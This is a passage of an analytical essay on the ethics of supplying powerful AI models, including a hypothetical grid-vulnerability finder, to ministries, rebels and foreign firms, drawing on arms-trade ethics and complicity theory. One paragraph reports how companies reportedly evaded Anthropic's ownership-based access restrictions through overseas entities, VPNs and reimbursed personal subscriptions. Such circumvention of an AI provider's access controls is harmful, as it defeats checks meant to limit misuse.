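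Some people will still feel that a buyer's bad intention makes the sale wrong even if no harm follows. Someone who sells a ladder to a self-declared burglar seems to do wrong even if the ladder is too short. That may only show a fault in the seller's attitude, but the distinction makes little practical difference. A supplier that knows about a planned attack can rarely be sure that its help would be useless to the attackers, so it should refuse anyway.

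### A democratic ally

An energy ministry in a friendly democracy with a good record is the easiest buyer to approve. The country's courts, opposition parties and journalists can expose misuse at home, but they protect foreigners less well because foreigners can't vote there.

The buyer's future is harder to judge. In a footnote to *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, Christensen describes legitimate but unstable states as an especially difficult case. Their urgent need may give them the strongest claim to weapons, but whoever overthrows them will get those weapons. Two democracies with the same good intentions can therefore deserve different answers if one might fall to a coup next year. The supplier could give both hosted access, because it can close the account if militants take over. It would have much more reason to refuse to give the model weights to the less stable one.

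### A state that oppresses its citizens

The judgement changes if the ministry belongs to a government that tortures its critics. The right to security, which justified some arms sales, also forbids every state to take away people's physical safety, at home or abroad. Christensen argues that a state breaks this duty when it arms a regime that kills and injures its own people. His example is Uzbekistan, which received large quantities of American weapons after September 11, 2001. The US State Department's own report for 2006 recorded that Uzbek security forces routinely tortured detainees.

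On his account, the police use weapons directly in such abuses, and weapons also strengthen the government against dissidents and against foreign states that might step in to protect people. The flaw-finding model could have the same effects. The police could use it to break into journalists' phones, and other countries would be more reluctant to confront a government that could cut off their electricity.

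The best reply comes from Christensen's own later work. In *Arming the Outlaws* (2019), he starts from a presumption against arming "outlaw states", meaning oppressive or aggressive ones, and asks whether anything can overturn it. He considers the argument that such states can have legitimate security interests. An oppressive government can itself be the victim of wrongful aggression, and its resistance can protect the population even if its rulers mainly want to stay in power. In an article for general readers in The Conversation, *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified*, he gives the example of the American Lend-Lease programme of the Second World War, which supplied arms that helped the Soviet Union resist the Nazis, who would have imposed an even worse oppression.

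This is probably a smaller retreat than it seems from his earlier position that states must not sell weapons to oppressive regimes, because different people benefit. The argument he rejected in 2015 would have justified harming Uzbek prisoners to make Americans safer. Under Lend-Lease, many of the people the weapons protected lived under the regime that received them.

He also limits the exception to transfers that do better than every other available option, including other kinds of help. Arms always do badly in that comparison, because a regime can turn them on its own people, pass them on or lose them to looters. He thinks that cases like Lend-Lease are rare and that arming such a state is hard to justify even in the most favourable circumstances.

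The legitimate need may arise more often for cyber defence, because invasions by an even worse regime are uncommon but hackers constantly probe power grids. A winter blackout endangers political prisoners along with everyone else. The same comparison of options also favours providing the ministry with a service over giving it the model, because a service would protect the population and give the police almost nothing useful. The objection that this leaves the regime with more money for its prisons applies equally to selling it vaccines.

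Hosted access falls somewhere in between. The supplier could watch for requests unrelated to electricity, but it might not recognise every one, because the same flaw in an ordinary operating system could give access to a control room or a dissident's laptop.

### A state that attacks its neighbours

Suppose instead that the ministry's government treats its own citizens decently but has seized part of a neighbouring country. Christensen says most of his case against arming oppressive regimes also applies to aggressive ones. But the difference matters for AI, because a purely defensive service is less innocent when the buyer is an aggressor.

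If the neighbour uses the same control equipment, the supplier could withhold its list of faults until the neighbour has made the repairs. It would be harder to avoid making the aggressor more willing to attack. A government that fears retaliation against its own power supply has a reason not to attack, and securing its grid removes that reason. Supplying air-defence missiles raises the same problem, because the country they protect may be bombing another country's cities.

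But patients in the aggressor's hospitals did not start the war, and they don't lose their right to physical safety because their government started it. A third country or criminals could also wrongfully attack the aggressor. The supplier could reasonably help secure hospitals and water systems, where a successful attack would mostly hurt civilians. It should probably refuse to secure the power supply of arms factories and army bases while the war lasts. If it can't secure the rest of the grid separately, the case for helping with the grid is much weaker than it was for the oppressive state.

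### An armed group fighting an oppressive regime

The last buyer is an armed group that has taken a region from an oppressive government and now runs its power station. It wants the model to keep the government's hackers out. Its cause may be better than that of any regime discussed so far, but it has a short record and no courts to restrain it.

Christensen accepts that outsiders may sometimes support rebels, but only if the rebels have a just cause, the war is necessary and prevents at least as much harm as it does, and there is good reason to expect that the rebels won't attack civilians. Even then, he thinks that supplying weapons is a troubling way to support them. If the rebels start killing civilians, a state that sent troops or aircraft can call them home, but a state that sent weapons can't get them back.

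A rebel group that begins with good intentions is quite likely to change. Christensen draws on the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who explains that a regime under threat often punishes people for joining a rebellion. This gives the rebels a strong incentive to punish people for staying out, and they may end up executing villagers who refuse to fight.

Some suppliers can take an AI capability back. Christensen, who objected to arming rebels, imagined future weapons that a supplier could destroy remotely, and said that a state sending them could end its support as easily as a state that had sent troops. Hosted access comes close to that because the supplier can cut it off, although the group would keep the flaws it had already found. Most of Christensen's objection therefore doesn't apply to hosted access, but all of it applies when the supplier hands over weights, because the supplier can't take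 those back.

Pattison raises three objections that apply even if the rebels never change. The supplier often doesn't know who the rebels are or how they will fight, and has much less control over them than over its own soldiers. Arming them may also prompt the government to arm itself further, and the weapons may end up with other groups. In 2014, for example, Islamic State militants reportedly obtained weapons that the United States had airdropped for the Kurds fighting them.

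Pattison supports the worry about escalation with Matthew Moore's study of 114 civil wars between 1946 and 2002. Rebels in these wars never received major conventional weapons without the government also receiving arms from another source. Moore also found that arming either side generally increased the bloodshed and did not shorten the war. The study is strong evidence against expecting a quick victory, but weaker evidence that arming rebels causes governments to arm, because a government fighting a civil war has good reason to buy weapons whatever the rebels receive.

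The philosopher Ned Dobos, whom Pattison discusses, gives a more principled reply. Dobos argues that people whose government violates their basic rights may defend themselves, and that they don't lose that right because somebody else will react badly. He also argues that outsiders who help them should not have to answer for those reactions. Pattison accepts that another party's choice somewhat reduces the supplier's responsibility, but insists that the supplier must still consider results it can foresee. This seems right, since the people who would die in the escalation have rights too.

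Pattison leaves room for exceptions, such as when a supplier knows the rebels well and has real control over what they do, or when arming them is the only feasible way to stop mass killing. Pattison mentions the Bosnian Muslims in the 1990s and the fighters against apartheid in South Africa as possible cases.

For the group with the power station, a service or closely monitored hosted access could meet the same conditions more easily than weapons could. Model weights would be a poor choice even for a trustworthy group, because the group would need an expensive computing facility to run the strongest models, and the government could bomb the facility or capture it with the weights inside.

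### Why present intentions are a weak guarantee

Established governments change their behaviour as well. Christensen recounts that Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas against peaceful protesters in September 2014. In July 2015 Britain issued an open licence letting a company sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment. In 2019 the police fired thousands of rounds of tear gas at much larger protests. Britain then announced that it would license no further sales but left the existing licences in force. It imposed a new embargo only after China brought in a harsh anti-sedition law.

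The British government had a warning in 2014 and could have acted on it before the next delivery. A company that has sent model weights abroad cannot respond this way, because the buyer already has the model. If an election or a coup replaces the buyer's government, the new ministers will control the model without having made the old ministers' promises.

A state can have several intentions at once, even without a change of government. The engineers in the energy ministry may sincerely want to repair the grid while officers in the intelligence service want to attack a neighbouring country's. If the intelligence service can order the ministry to share its files, the supplier has to judge the intelligence service's intentions too, even though only the ministry signed the letter.

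However, the danger from any one copy declines as defences improve. A copied model may soon be too weak to breach well-maintained systems, as GPT-5.6 Sol was with the Zero Energy network, particularly if defenders use newer models to repair them. This protection is less reliable for power companies, which keep some control equipment for decades and may repair it slowly. A supplier of weights might need the buyer's good intentions to last a year or two if the likely target is a software company, but much longer if it is a neglected power grid.

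### How the EU tests a recipient

Governments that license arms exports have to turn these concerns into questions that an official can answer. In 2008 the European Union's governments adopted a common position, since revised, that sets out eight criteria for judging licence applications. Each member state still makes its own decisions.

| Criterion | What the official examines | Effect on the decision |
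|---|---|---|
| International obligations | Sanctions, embargoes and non-proliferation agreements | Must refuse if the export would breach them |
| Human rights and the laws of war | The recipient country's respect for both | Must refuse if there is a clear risk of internal repression or serious violations of the laws of war |
| Internal situation | Tensions and armed conflict inside the country | Must refuse if the export would provoke, prolong or worsen them |
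| Regional peace | Conflicts with neighbours and territorial claims | Must refuse if there is a clear risk of aggressive use against another country |
| Security of members and allies | The effect on their security, and the risk of use against them | Must take it into account |
| Conduct towards other states | Attitude to terrorism, alliances and respect for international law | Must take it into account |
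| Diversion | The risk that the item reaches other users or that someone copies its technology | Must take it into account |
| Technical and economic capacity | Whether the purchase suits the country's means and needs | Must take it into account |

None of the criteria requires the official to prove what the buyer intends. The oppressive state and the aggressor would fail because there is a "clear risk" of misuse, and the main evidence for that risk is their past conduct. Being friendly with the exporting country would not help them, because under the common position members' own defence and security interests cannot affect the criteria on human rights and regional peace. This rules out the argument that a government may arm a torturer who helps to protect that government's citizens.

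The criteria deal less well with changes in a buyer's intentions. Since 2019 the common position has encouraged governments to reassess a licence when new information becomes available. Reassessment can stop a shipment of rifles partway through, but it doesn't help once a buyer has downloaded a model file.

They were also written for military equipment, and apply directly to dual-use goods only where there are serious grounds to believe that the army, the police or a similar body will be the end user. An energy ministry asking for the flaw-finding model would not obviously meet that condition, although officials must consider the same concerns under the EU's separate rules on dual-use exports.

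Written criteria do not guarantee restraint either. In the two decades after the Cold War, Britain, France and Germany generally did not favour democracies or countries with good human rights records when they exported arms. Their economic and security interests explained their sales better. "Clear risk" has no fixed threshold, so a government that wants to make a sale can usually conclude that the risk is not clear enough to prevent it.

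### Ownership as a stand-in for intention

A company that provides hosted access to millions of customers can't study each one for weeks, as an official might study a single ministry. It needs criteria it can check faster, and nationality and ownership are tempting because they appear on documents.

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic adopted a rule restricting access based on an organisation's ownership. It already refused to serve certain regions, including China, but companies from those regions were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that the new rule excludes any organisation controlled from an unsupported region through its ownership, wherever it operates. That includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. The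 Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reported that no major US AI company had made such a change before.

The company's main argument is that laws in countries such as China can compel a customer to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that the customer's staff would find this hard to resist whatever they wanted. The rule is therefore based on ownership, which indicates what a customer could later be forced to do. This is a better argument than saying that Chinese companies have bad intentions, which would be false of many of them.

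Anthropic also gives a strategic reason for the rule. It says the excluded companies could use its models to improve their own AI and compete with trusted American and allied firms. But a Chinese company that builds a better translation app has not attacked or repressed anyone, so competition can't justify the rule if its purpose is to prevent those harms. Competition is relevant if the purpose is to keep democracies ahead in AI, but Anthropic then needs to defend that larger aim.

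As a test for danger, the rule excludes too many customers. It bars a toy maker in Singapore with a Chinese parent company as well as a supplier to the Chinese army. Anthropic could reply that it can't tell which of them the Chinese government will approach, and that the toy maker can use another model. That reply is persuasive for a model that can break into well-defended networks, but less so for one that drafts emails.

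The rule also misses dangerous customers. An oppressive government passes the ownership test if its country is on Anthropic's supported list, and a criminal gang passes if it registers a company in London. A 50 per cent threshold can miss an investor who owns 40 per cent of the shares but has a decisive say in how the company is run. Anthropic's wording partly covers this because it includes forms of foreign control other than majority ownership, but outsiders often can't see them.

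Buyers can also lie about who they are or buy through someone else. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had used overseas entities, cloud services and virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, to reach Claude. According to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, and other companies bought access through foreign subsidiaries on Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic responded by tightening its detection.

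A general weakness of using identity checks to guard against bad intentions is that buyers can lie about who they are. An honest subsidiary will declare its owners and lose access, while a state hacking group will invent a company with acceptable ones. Anthropic's ownership rule is therefore better at stopping large companies from building openly on its models than at stopping a small team that plans to misuse them. The rule still has some value, because a company can't easily build a product on a model it has to hide using, and some companies will decide that evading the rule isn't worth the trouble.

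### Fairness to individuals

The ownership rule applies to organisations, but it also affects their employees. In November 2026 Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule dated from the previous year. An engineer in Armenia can lose access to Claude at work because the employer is Russian-owned. This is a burden, but it follows from the argument about compulsion, since the employer may have to obey the Russian government.

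Treating a person's passport in the same way is harder to justify. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) reported in October that people had lost their accounts immediately after uploading Russian passports for an identity check. One was a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's published policy is based on location and does not mention citizenship. The company had not commented on the complaints.

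Anthropic may not have suspended the Claude accounts because of their users' passports. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone had led to the suspensions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reported that some users kept their accounts after showing Chinese passports while others lost theirs, which doesn't fit a simple ban by nationality. Anthropic also closes accounts for many other reasons. Yuan's *Claude封号简史* (2026), a Chinese history of the bans, reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The US order of June 2026 is a clearer case of exclusion by nationality, because it openly barred foreign nationals from two models.

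A supplier that used passports in this way would be relying on weak evidence. A Russian in New Zealand may have left Russia because of the war, and a Russian spy may carry a French passport. Nationality still has some relevance, because a government can put pressure on citizens abroad, for instance through relatives at home. But most people can't change their citizenship at a supplier's request, whereas a company can, at least in principle, change its owners. They also have little chance to disprove the suspicion if the supplier never tells them what it is.

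How much unfairness a supplier may accept depends on the harm it is trying to prevent. Closer checks on every foreigner who asks for the flaw-finding model without safeguards seem reasonable, since one mistaken approval could lead to a city losing power. Closing the account of someone who uses a filtered model to write a website prevents very little harm. A supplier that can separate these two kinds of access should save its strictest identity checks for the dangerous capability and judge its other customers by what they do with their accounts.

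## The supplier's responsibility for what the buyer does

A supplier can check its buyer carefully and still be wrong. Suppose the energy ministry receives the flaw-finding model, and a year later its officials use it to black out a city in the neighbouring country. The company would probably answer that it attacked nobody. The officials chose the target and cut the power, and they could have spent the year repairing their own grid. On this defence, the company isn't responsible for the blackout because the officials freely chose to cause it.

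The officials certainly did worse than the company. But an accomplice is someone who contributes to a wrong that another person commits, usually by choice, so if that person's free choice always cleared the contributor of responsibility, there would be hardly any accomplices. Criminal law punishes people who help with a robbery as well as the robber. Philosophers mostly agree. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, argues that contributing to someone else's wrong is always blameworthy, and Christensen holds that a state which arms an oppressive regime becomes complicit in its crimes. It is harder to say what turns a helper into an accomplice. It could be joining in a common project or making a difference to what happens.

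### Joining in a common project

In *Problematic Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz starts from harms that many people cause together. He writes that none of the airmen who bombed Dresden made a significant difference to the result. If people were responsible only for the difference they each made, none of the airmen would be responsible for the destruction of the city.

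Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, sets out Kutz's principle for such cases, which is that a person who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for what the others do, "independently of the actual difference I make". Taking part requires what Kutz calls a participatory intention, the intention to do one's share of something the group is doing. If one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic, the picnic explains both purchases, and each friend can say "We did it." Peter Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, stresses that Kutz means this principle to supplement, not replace, people's ordinary responsibility for harm they cause directly.

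If the company's staff adapted the model to the neighbour's control equipment and fixed the attack code when it failed, they took part in the attack in Kutz's sense, because their work makes sense only as a share of it. If the company wanted only the fee, its sale is closer to what Kutz calls facilitation, in which one person helps another do wrong without meaning to promote the wrong. He deals with facilitation separately. A supplier that joins in is therefore responsible for the attack under his main principle, but the principle gives little guidance about ordinary sales, which make up most transfers.

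### Weighing the contribution

Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin don't require a shared project. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they argue that blame for complicity depends on four things:

1. How bad the main wrong is, such as a blackout that kills hospital patients.
2. Whether the helper is responsible for having contributed, which requires that the helper acted voluntarily and knew, or could and should have known, both that the act contributed and that the result was wrong.
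3. How much the help contributed, or might have contributed.
4. How far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes this as an equation:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

In Lepora and Goodin's equation, responsibility multiplies everything else, so a bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but not to blame for it. Mellema thinks contributing is always blameworthy, but Lepora and Goodin seem right about the teller. Shared purpose only adds to the blame, so a supplier that would have preferred no blackout can still be heavily to blame. The equation shouldn't be taken too literally. Its second half leaves out badness, so approving of a prank could add as much blame as approving of a massacre.

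Lepora and Goodin also describe the blame as "pro tanto", meaning it counts against the act but other considerations may outweigh it. A supplier may be right to secure an aggressive state's water system even if doing so contributes slightly to the aggression.

### Knowing, suspecting and not asking

The two accounts differ most over a supplier that knows about the planned blackout and sells anyway. For Lepora and Goodin, the company is plainly responsible, because the wrong is grave, the company acts voluntarily with full knowledge, and the model may well be what makes the attack possible. On Kutz's account, knowledge alone does not make the company a participant. Kutz discusses an engineer who designs control modules for a large firm and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. He considers the engineer, who may dislike the firm's aims, complicit through constant interaction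 with it. A company that makes one delivery and never hears from the ministry again has no such interaction. Lepora and Goodin's answer is more believable here, because people who lose power in the blackout have as much reason to complain about a seller who didn't care as about one who wished them harm.

Suppliers more often suspect misuse than know of it. The ministry might ask whether the model works on a brand of control equipment that the neighbour's grid uses but its own doesn't. It may just be thinking of buying that brand. Under Lepora and Goodin's test, the company should have found out whatever was possible to discover and worth the time and effort. If one call to the manufacturer would have shown that the innocent explanation was false, the company is responsible even though it never learned the truth. If the plan to use the model against the neighbour was secret and a thorough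 inquiry found nothing, the company isn't to blame for not knowing.

It might still be wrong to hand over the weights before the odd question is explained, because Lepora and Goodin also count an act's possible contributions to wrongdoing.

A company might also prefer not to find out what a buyer plans to do. Kutz opens his chapter *Acting Together* with a dealer who sells a shotgun to a bank robber without checking the customer's police record, as the dealer should have. He asks whether the people who "committed bank robbery" include the dealer. Lepora and Goodin's minimum conditions for complicity accept "culpable ignorance" in place of knowledge, so not knowing about the robbery would not excuse the dealer. Without that rule, any supplier could escape blame by telling its sales staff not to ask what the model was for.

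Their test has an awkward result. If the ministry would have lied so well that no question could have exposed the plan, the company could not have known about it, and Lepora and Goodin would not hold the company responsible for the blackout. Yet the company did not know that asking would be useless when it decided not to ask. The natural response is to blame it for recklessness towards everyone the model could hurt, whether or not an attack followed. A policy of not asking is more reckless than one botched inquiry because it applies to every customer.

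### Foreseeable uses of a general-purpose model

A company that publishes a model's weights has no particular buyer to ask about. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that it is still responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses, whatever it intended. They imagine a machine that kills a stranger whenever someone takes ten breaths in 50.17 seconds. Someone who sets it off without ever having heard of it is not to blame for the death, but someone who throws a rock at another person's head is to blame for the injury, even if they refused to think about where the rock would land. Trusilo and Danks conclude that developers of civilian AI have some initial responsibility for its use in conflict, because anyone in the industry can foresee that use.

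Trusilo and Danks reject the comparison between an AI supplier and a hammer manufacturer, whom nobody blames for a murder. They argue that AI is "omni-use" and strengthens other technologies in a way that earlier inventions did not. Aircraft technology can make a missile fly, but it can't design the missile or combine the sensor data that guides it. As an example of unplanned use, they describe how the defence contractor Palantir built a battlefield assistant on an open-source language model from EleutherAI. They found no evidence that the model's developers had meant it for war.

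This makes the opposite objection more pressing. If a model can do almost anything, almost any use of it is foreseeable, and its developer seems to be responsible for every ransom note and forged essay written with it. Trusilo and Danks don't define "reasonably", since they think military use is foreseeable on any sensible definition. That may be enough to show that developers have some responsibility, but it doesn't help them decide which transfers to refuse.

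The objection shows that foreseeability cannot be the whole test. A supplier also has to ask how likely the harmful use is, how bad it would be and how much the model would add to what the buyer could already do. Trusilo and Danks themselves propose a comparison that would help answer the last question, in which developers test how panels of experts and non-experts perform with a model, for instance military commanders and college students planning an operation. A chatbot adds almost nothing to a criminal's ability to write a ransom note. But if students using the flaw-finding model could break into an electricity substation, the supplier would know that the model gives non-experts a dangerous ability, which a hammer manufacturer doesn't have to worry about.

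Trusilo and Danks also propose hiding identifying marks in a model's weights, and monitoring and reporting its use in conflicts. They say that taking all three steps can reduce or even eliminate a developer's responsibility. A reduction is plausible, but it is doubtful that a supplier that hands over weights can eliminate its responsibility this way. Marks in the weights help investigators trace a captured copy to its maker, but usually after the harm, and the supplier can't monitor a model on someone else's computers. Testing can even increase the supplier's blame, because a company that finds out its model can black out a city and ships it unchanged does so knowingly. A company that never tested its model is no better, though, because it should have known.

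### The Arms Trade Treaty

The United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) turns similar standards of knowledge and risk into duties for governments. Article 6 forbids a state to authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks directed against civilians or other war crimes. If Article 6 doesn't forbid an export, Article 7 requires the state to assess the risks before authorising it, including the risks that the arms would undermine peace and security or could be used in serious violations of human rights law or the laws of war, in terrorism or in organised crime. The state must also consider measures to reduce these risks, and must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains.

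The treaty defines neither "knowledge" nor "overriding", so some governments declared their own interpretations when they joined. According to the United Nations' record of the treaty, Switzerland and Liechtenstein take knowledge to mean having reliable information that gives substantial grounds for believing the crimes would happen. They call a risk overriding when the harm is more likely than not, even after precautions. New Zealand refuses an export if the risk is substantial. An official who saw a 30 per cent chance that a buyer would attack civilians could approve the sale under the Swiss reading, but would probably have to refuse it under New Zealand's. New Zealand's reading is easier to defend for something as harmful as a long blackout, because even a 30 per cent chance would put people in serious danger.

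If the treaty applied to the flaw-finding model, an official who knew of a planned wartime attack on a civilian grid would have to refuse the export under Article 6. One who only suspected it would have to assess the risk objectively under Article 7. An official who chose not to ask might escape Article 6, which depends on what the state knows, but would breach Article 7 by failing to make that assessment. The treaty therefore guards fairly well against deliberate ignorance before an export, but less well afterwards, because a state that learns something new is only "encouraged" to reconsider.

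The Arms Trade Treaty does not cover AI models. It applies to eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks to small arms, and to their ammunition and parts. It has 118 parties, including China, which joined in 2020. The United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not become a party. These two countries make nearly all the leading models, but only China is bound by the treaty.

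The duties also fall on states, so victims who want to hold a company responsible need some other law, and in the United States that has become harder to find. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, alleged that the technology company Cisco had developed customised surveillance software in California and sold it to the Chinese authorities, who used it to identify, arrest and torture them. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ended their claims under two federal laws (*Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, 2026). The majority held that courts may not create new grounds for suing over violations of international law, and that the federal torture statute doesn't cover people who aid torturers.

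Scheffer (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, objects that the court removed any chance to examine what Cisco had contributed. Scheffer had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, but the description is fair, because the judgment concerns who may create a right to sue. If the allegations are true, Lepora and Goodin's factors would still count heavily against Cisco, especially because it tailored the product to the customer. Scheffer notes that victims may still bring such claims in state and foreign courts.

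### Hosting compared with a single sale

A company that hosts the model for the ministry is more closely involved in a blackout than one that sold the weights. Its computers generate the attack code with each request, and it could close the account at any time. In their summary of *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin grade contributions partly by how proximate, frequent and reversible they are. Hosting is more proximate and frequent than a sale. It also looks more like the constant interaction that made Kutz's engineer complicit, although the engineer worked for the wrongdoer and the host does not.

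However, counting the supplier's acts can be a misleading way to judge its responsibility. A porter who unlocks one flat at a time for a burglar takes part in every burglary. A landlord who gives the burglar a master key acts only once, but that act opens just as many doors, and nobody can stop the burglar at the next one. Similarly, a supplier of weights can't excuse itself by saying it no longer has control, because it gave up that control when it made the sale.

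Selling weights needs more justification before the transfer than hosting a service does, because a mistake about the buyer will be permanent. Once the service is running, the host has more opportunities to do wrong than the seller. The porter who unlocks the first flat may believe the burglar lives there, but by the third flat, when the burglar is carrying a television, that belief no longer excuses him. Similarly, a host that keeps serving the ministry after seeing it probe the neighbour's grid makes a new and worse choice each day. The seller of weights has fewer choices left, but it still has duties. If it learns of the attack, it can warn the neighbour and help with repairs.

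American copyright law is now much more lenient about continuing service. In March 2026 the Supreme Court threw out a billion-dollar verdict against Cox, an internet provider that had kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it, so knowledge alone is not enough.

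There are good reasons not to copy this rule into ethics. An illegal download does far less harm than a blackout, and cutting off a household's internet is a heavy penalty for it. Cox also only carried its subscribers' data, whereas the flaw-finding model does much of the attacker's work. The case still raises a fair point about scale, because a host with millions of customers always knows that some of them are misusing its service. That general knowledge gives it a reason to look for misuse but doesn't make it an accomplice every time misuse occurs. Its responsibility is greater once it has good evidence about a particular account.

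The lower courts had also considered a second theory, which makes a provider liable if it profits directly from infringement that it could supervise. Cox avoided liability under this theory because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did. A model host that charges by the request would find it harder to argue that it doesn't profit directly from misuse, because it earns more with each request a government ministry makes while looking for a way into a neighbouring country's power grid.

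### Company, engineers, cloud host and state

The company's engineers, the firm whose data centre runs the model and the state that licensed the transfer may also have contributed to the blackout.

| Party | What it contributes | What it could find out | How it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Builds and supplies the model | The buyer's stated purpose, and the requests if it hosts the model | Refuse the sale or close a hosted account |
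| Engineers | Train the model, adapt it or support the buyer | Anything from nothing to the whole plan, depending on the job | Object, refuse the task or resign |
| Cloud host | Rents out the computers | Who pays and how much power they use, usually not the requests | End the rental |
| Licensing state | Permits the transfer | Intelligence about the buyer's government | Refuse, suspend or withdraw the licence |

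The company's and the state's shares of blame don't have to add up to a hundred per cent. Lepora and Goodin describe a man, Sam, who threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman. Jim shoots her, which is worse than making the threat, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. Each man's blame depends on the wrong and on his own part in it, not on how much blame the other bears. The company therefore can't reduce its share by showing that the state was careless too.

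A licence gives the company only a limited excuse. Christensen thinks the duty not to arm oppressors binds companies as well as states, and that a state must also stop its companies from breaking that duty. The company may reasonably rely on officials for things it can't check, such as a foreign army's plans, but not on a licence it obtained by not disclosing the ministry's odd question about the neighbour's equipment. If the state ordered the company to supply the model, much of the blame would move to the state, depending on how severe the penalty for refusing was. If the state wanted the neighbour attacked, it would share the ministry's purpose and might be a full partner in the wrong.

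Engineers often say that they only do the technical work. Kutz considers Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory receives US Defense Department money for technology that will probably end up in weapons. He rejects her claim that she only works in the lab, because her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Pauer-Studer agrees with his conclusion but thinks he relies too much on psychology, since some people can keep describing their work this way without discomfort. She would ask whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution she works for.

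On Kutz's account, an engineer at the AI company joins the company's project of supplying the model. The engineer therefore shares responsibility for a reckless sale without becoming one of the ministry's attackers. By Lepora and Goodin's factors, some engineers are more responsible than others. An engineer who improved the model's general coding skill two years earlier contributed little that was specific to the blackout and could hardly have known about it. One who spent a month adapting the model for control equipment that the ministry doesn't own contributed more and had good reason to ask why.

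The cloud host usually has the weakest connection to the attack, because it rents the same machines to thousands of customers and seldom sees what they run. But if the company sold the weights and the ministry runs them in a rented data centre abroad, the cloud host may be the only party that can still switch the model off. Once it receives a credible warning about the attack, it can no longer claim ignorance, and like a company that hosts its own model, it chooses each day whether to keep the model running.

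## The argument that someone else will sell

A supplier may accept that it would share the blame for a blackout and still argue that the blackout would have happened anyway. Suppose the energy ministry belongs to the government that has seized part of a neighbouring country, and the company is about to refuse to supply it with the model's weights. The ministry then forwards an offer from a rival supplier abroad for a model that is nearly as good and costs about the same. The company's sales director argues that a refusal would protect nobody and only give the fee to a competitor.

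Arms exporters have argued this way for decades. After Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called its origin "a rather immaterial point", because the police could have bought the gas from the United States. Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument, and notes that people also used it to defend arming South Africa under apartheid. At its strongest, it runs like this:

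1. The evidence shows that if this supplier refuses, the buyer will get an equivalent capability from someone else.
2. The people whom the buyer might harm would therefore be no better off if the supplier refused.
3. A sale that leaves nobody worse off than a refusal would is not wrong.
4. The supplier may therefore make the sale.

The argument that someone else will sell combines a factual claim, that another seller would supply the buyer, with a moral claim, that a sale can't be wrong if the buyer would get the capability anyway. Either claim could be false while the other is true.

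The word "evidence" matters because a seller can be right by luck. Christensen imagines an exporter who has good reason to think that nobody else is offering the weapons, sells them anyway, and later learns that somebody was. The sale made no difference, but the exporter took a serious risk with other people's lives. He also imagines an official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence, which would have supported it. He thinks this official acts wrongly too, because buyers rarely choose a supplier who has no advantage in quality or price, so the official should presume that a sale makes a difference until the evidence shows otherwise. The same presumption applies to the sales director, since the ministry's continued interest in this model suggests that the rival's may not be as good.

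### How much harm a refusal would prevent

To argue that someone else will sell, an exporter needs to know more than whether a willing rival exists. Christensen's list includes how much the rival can deliver, when, at what price, and whether the rival's government might block the sale. A simple formula shows how much these details matter.

Suppose the sale would enable an amount of harm h each year for T years. If the supplier refuses, a substitute that enables the same yearly harm arrives with probability s, after a delay of d years. The expected harm that the sale adds is then:

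hT − sh(T − d)

The term hT is the harm if the supplier sells, and the rest of the formula is the expected harm if it refuses. Suppose the model would enable 10 units of harm a year for 5 years, and there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival will supply a substitute after one year. Selling leads to 50 units of harm and refusing to 0.8 × 10 × 4 = 32. The sale therefore adds 18 units, more than a third of the total, even though the buyer would probably have found another seller. Ten of those units come from the chance that no substitute ever arrives, and eight come from the year's delay if one does.

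| Case | Harm if the supplier sells | Expected harm if it refuses | Harm the sale adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| The substitute is certain and immediate | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The substitute enables half as much harm a year | 50 | 16 | 34 |
| The chance of a substitute is 50 per cent | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| The capability is dangerous for only 2 years | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| The substitute enables twice as much harm a year | 50 | 64 | −14 |

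Delay matters more for AI than for most weapons. An army that waits a year for rifles it will use for thirty years loses very little. But suppose a model that can break into networks stays dangerous for only two years. If there is the same 80 per cent chance of a substitute, and it would arrive a year later, refusing to sell prevents 60 per cent of the harm. The neighbouring country could spend that year repairing its grid.

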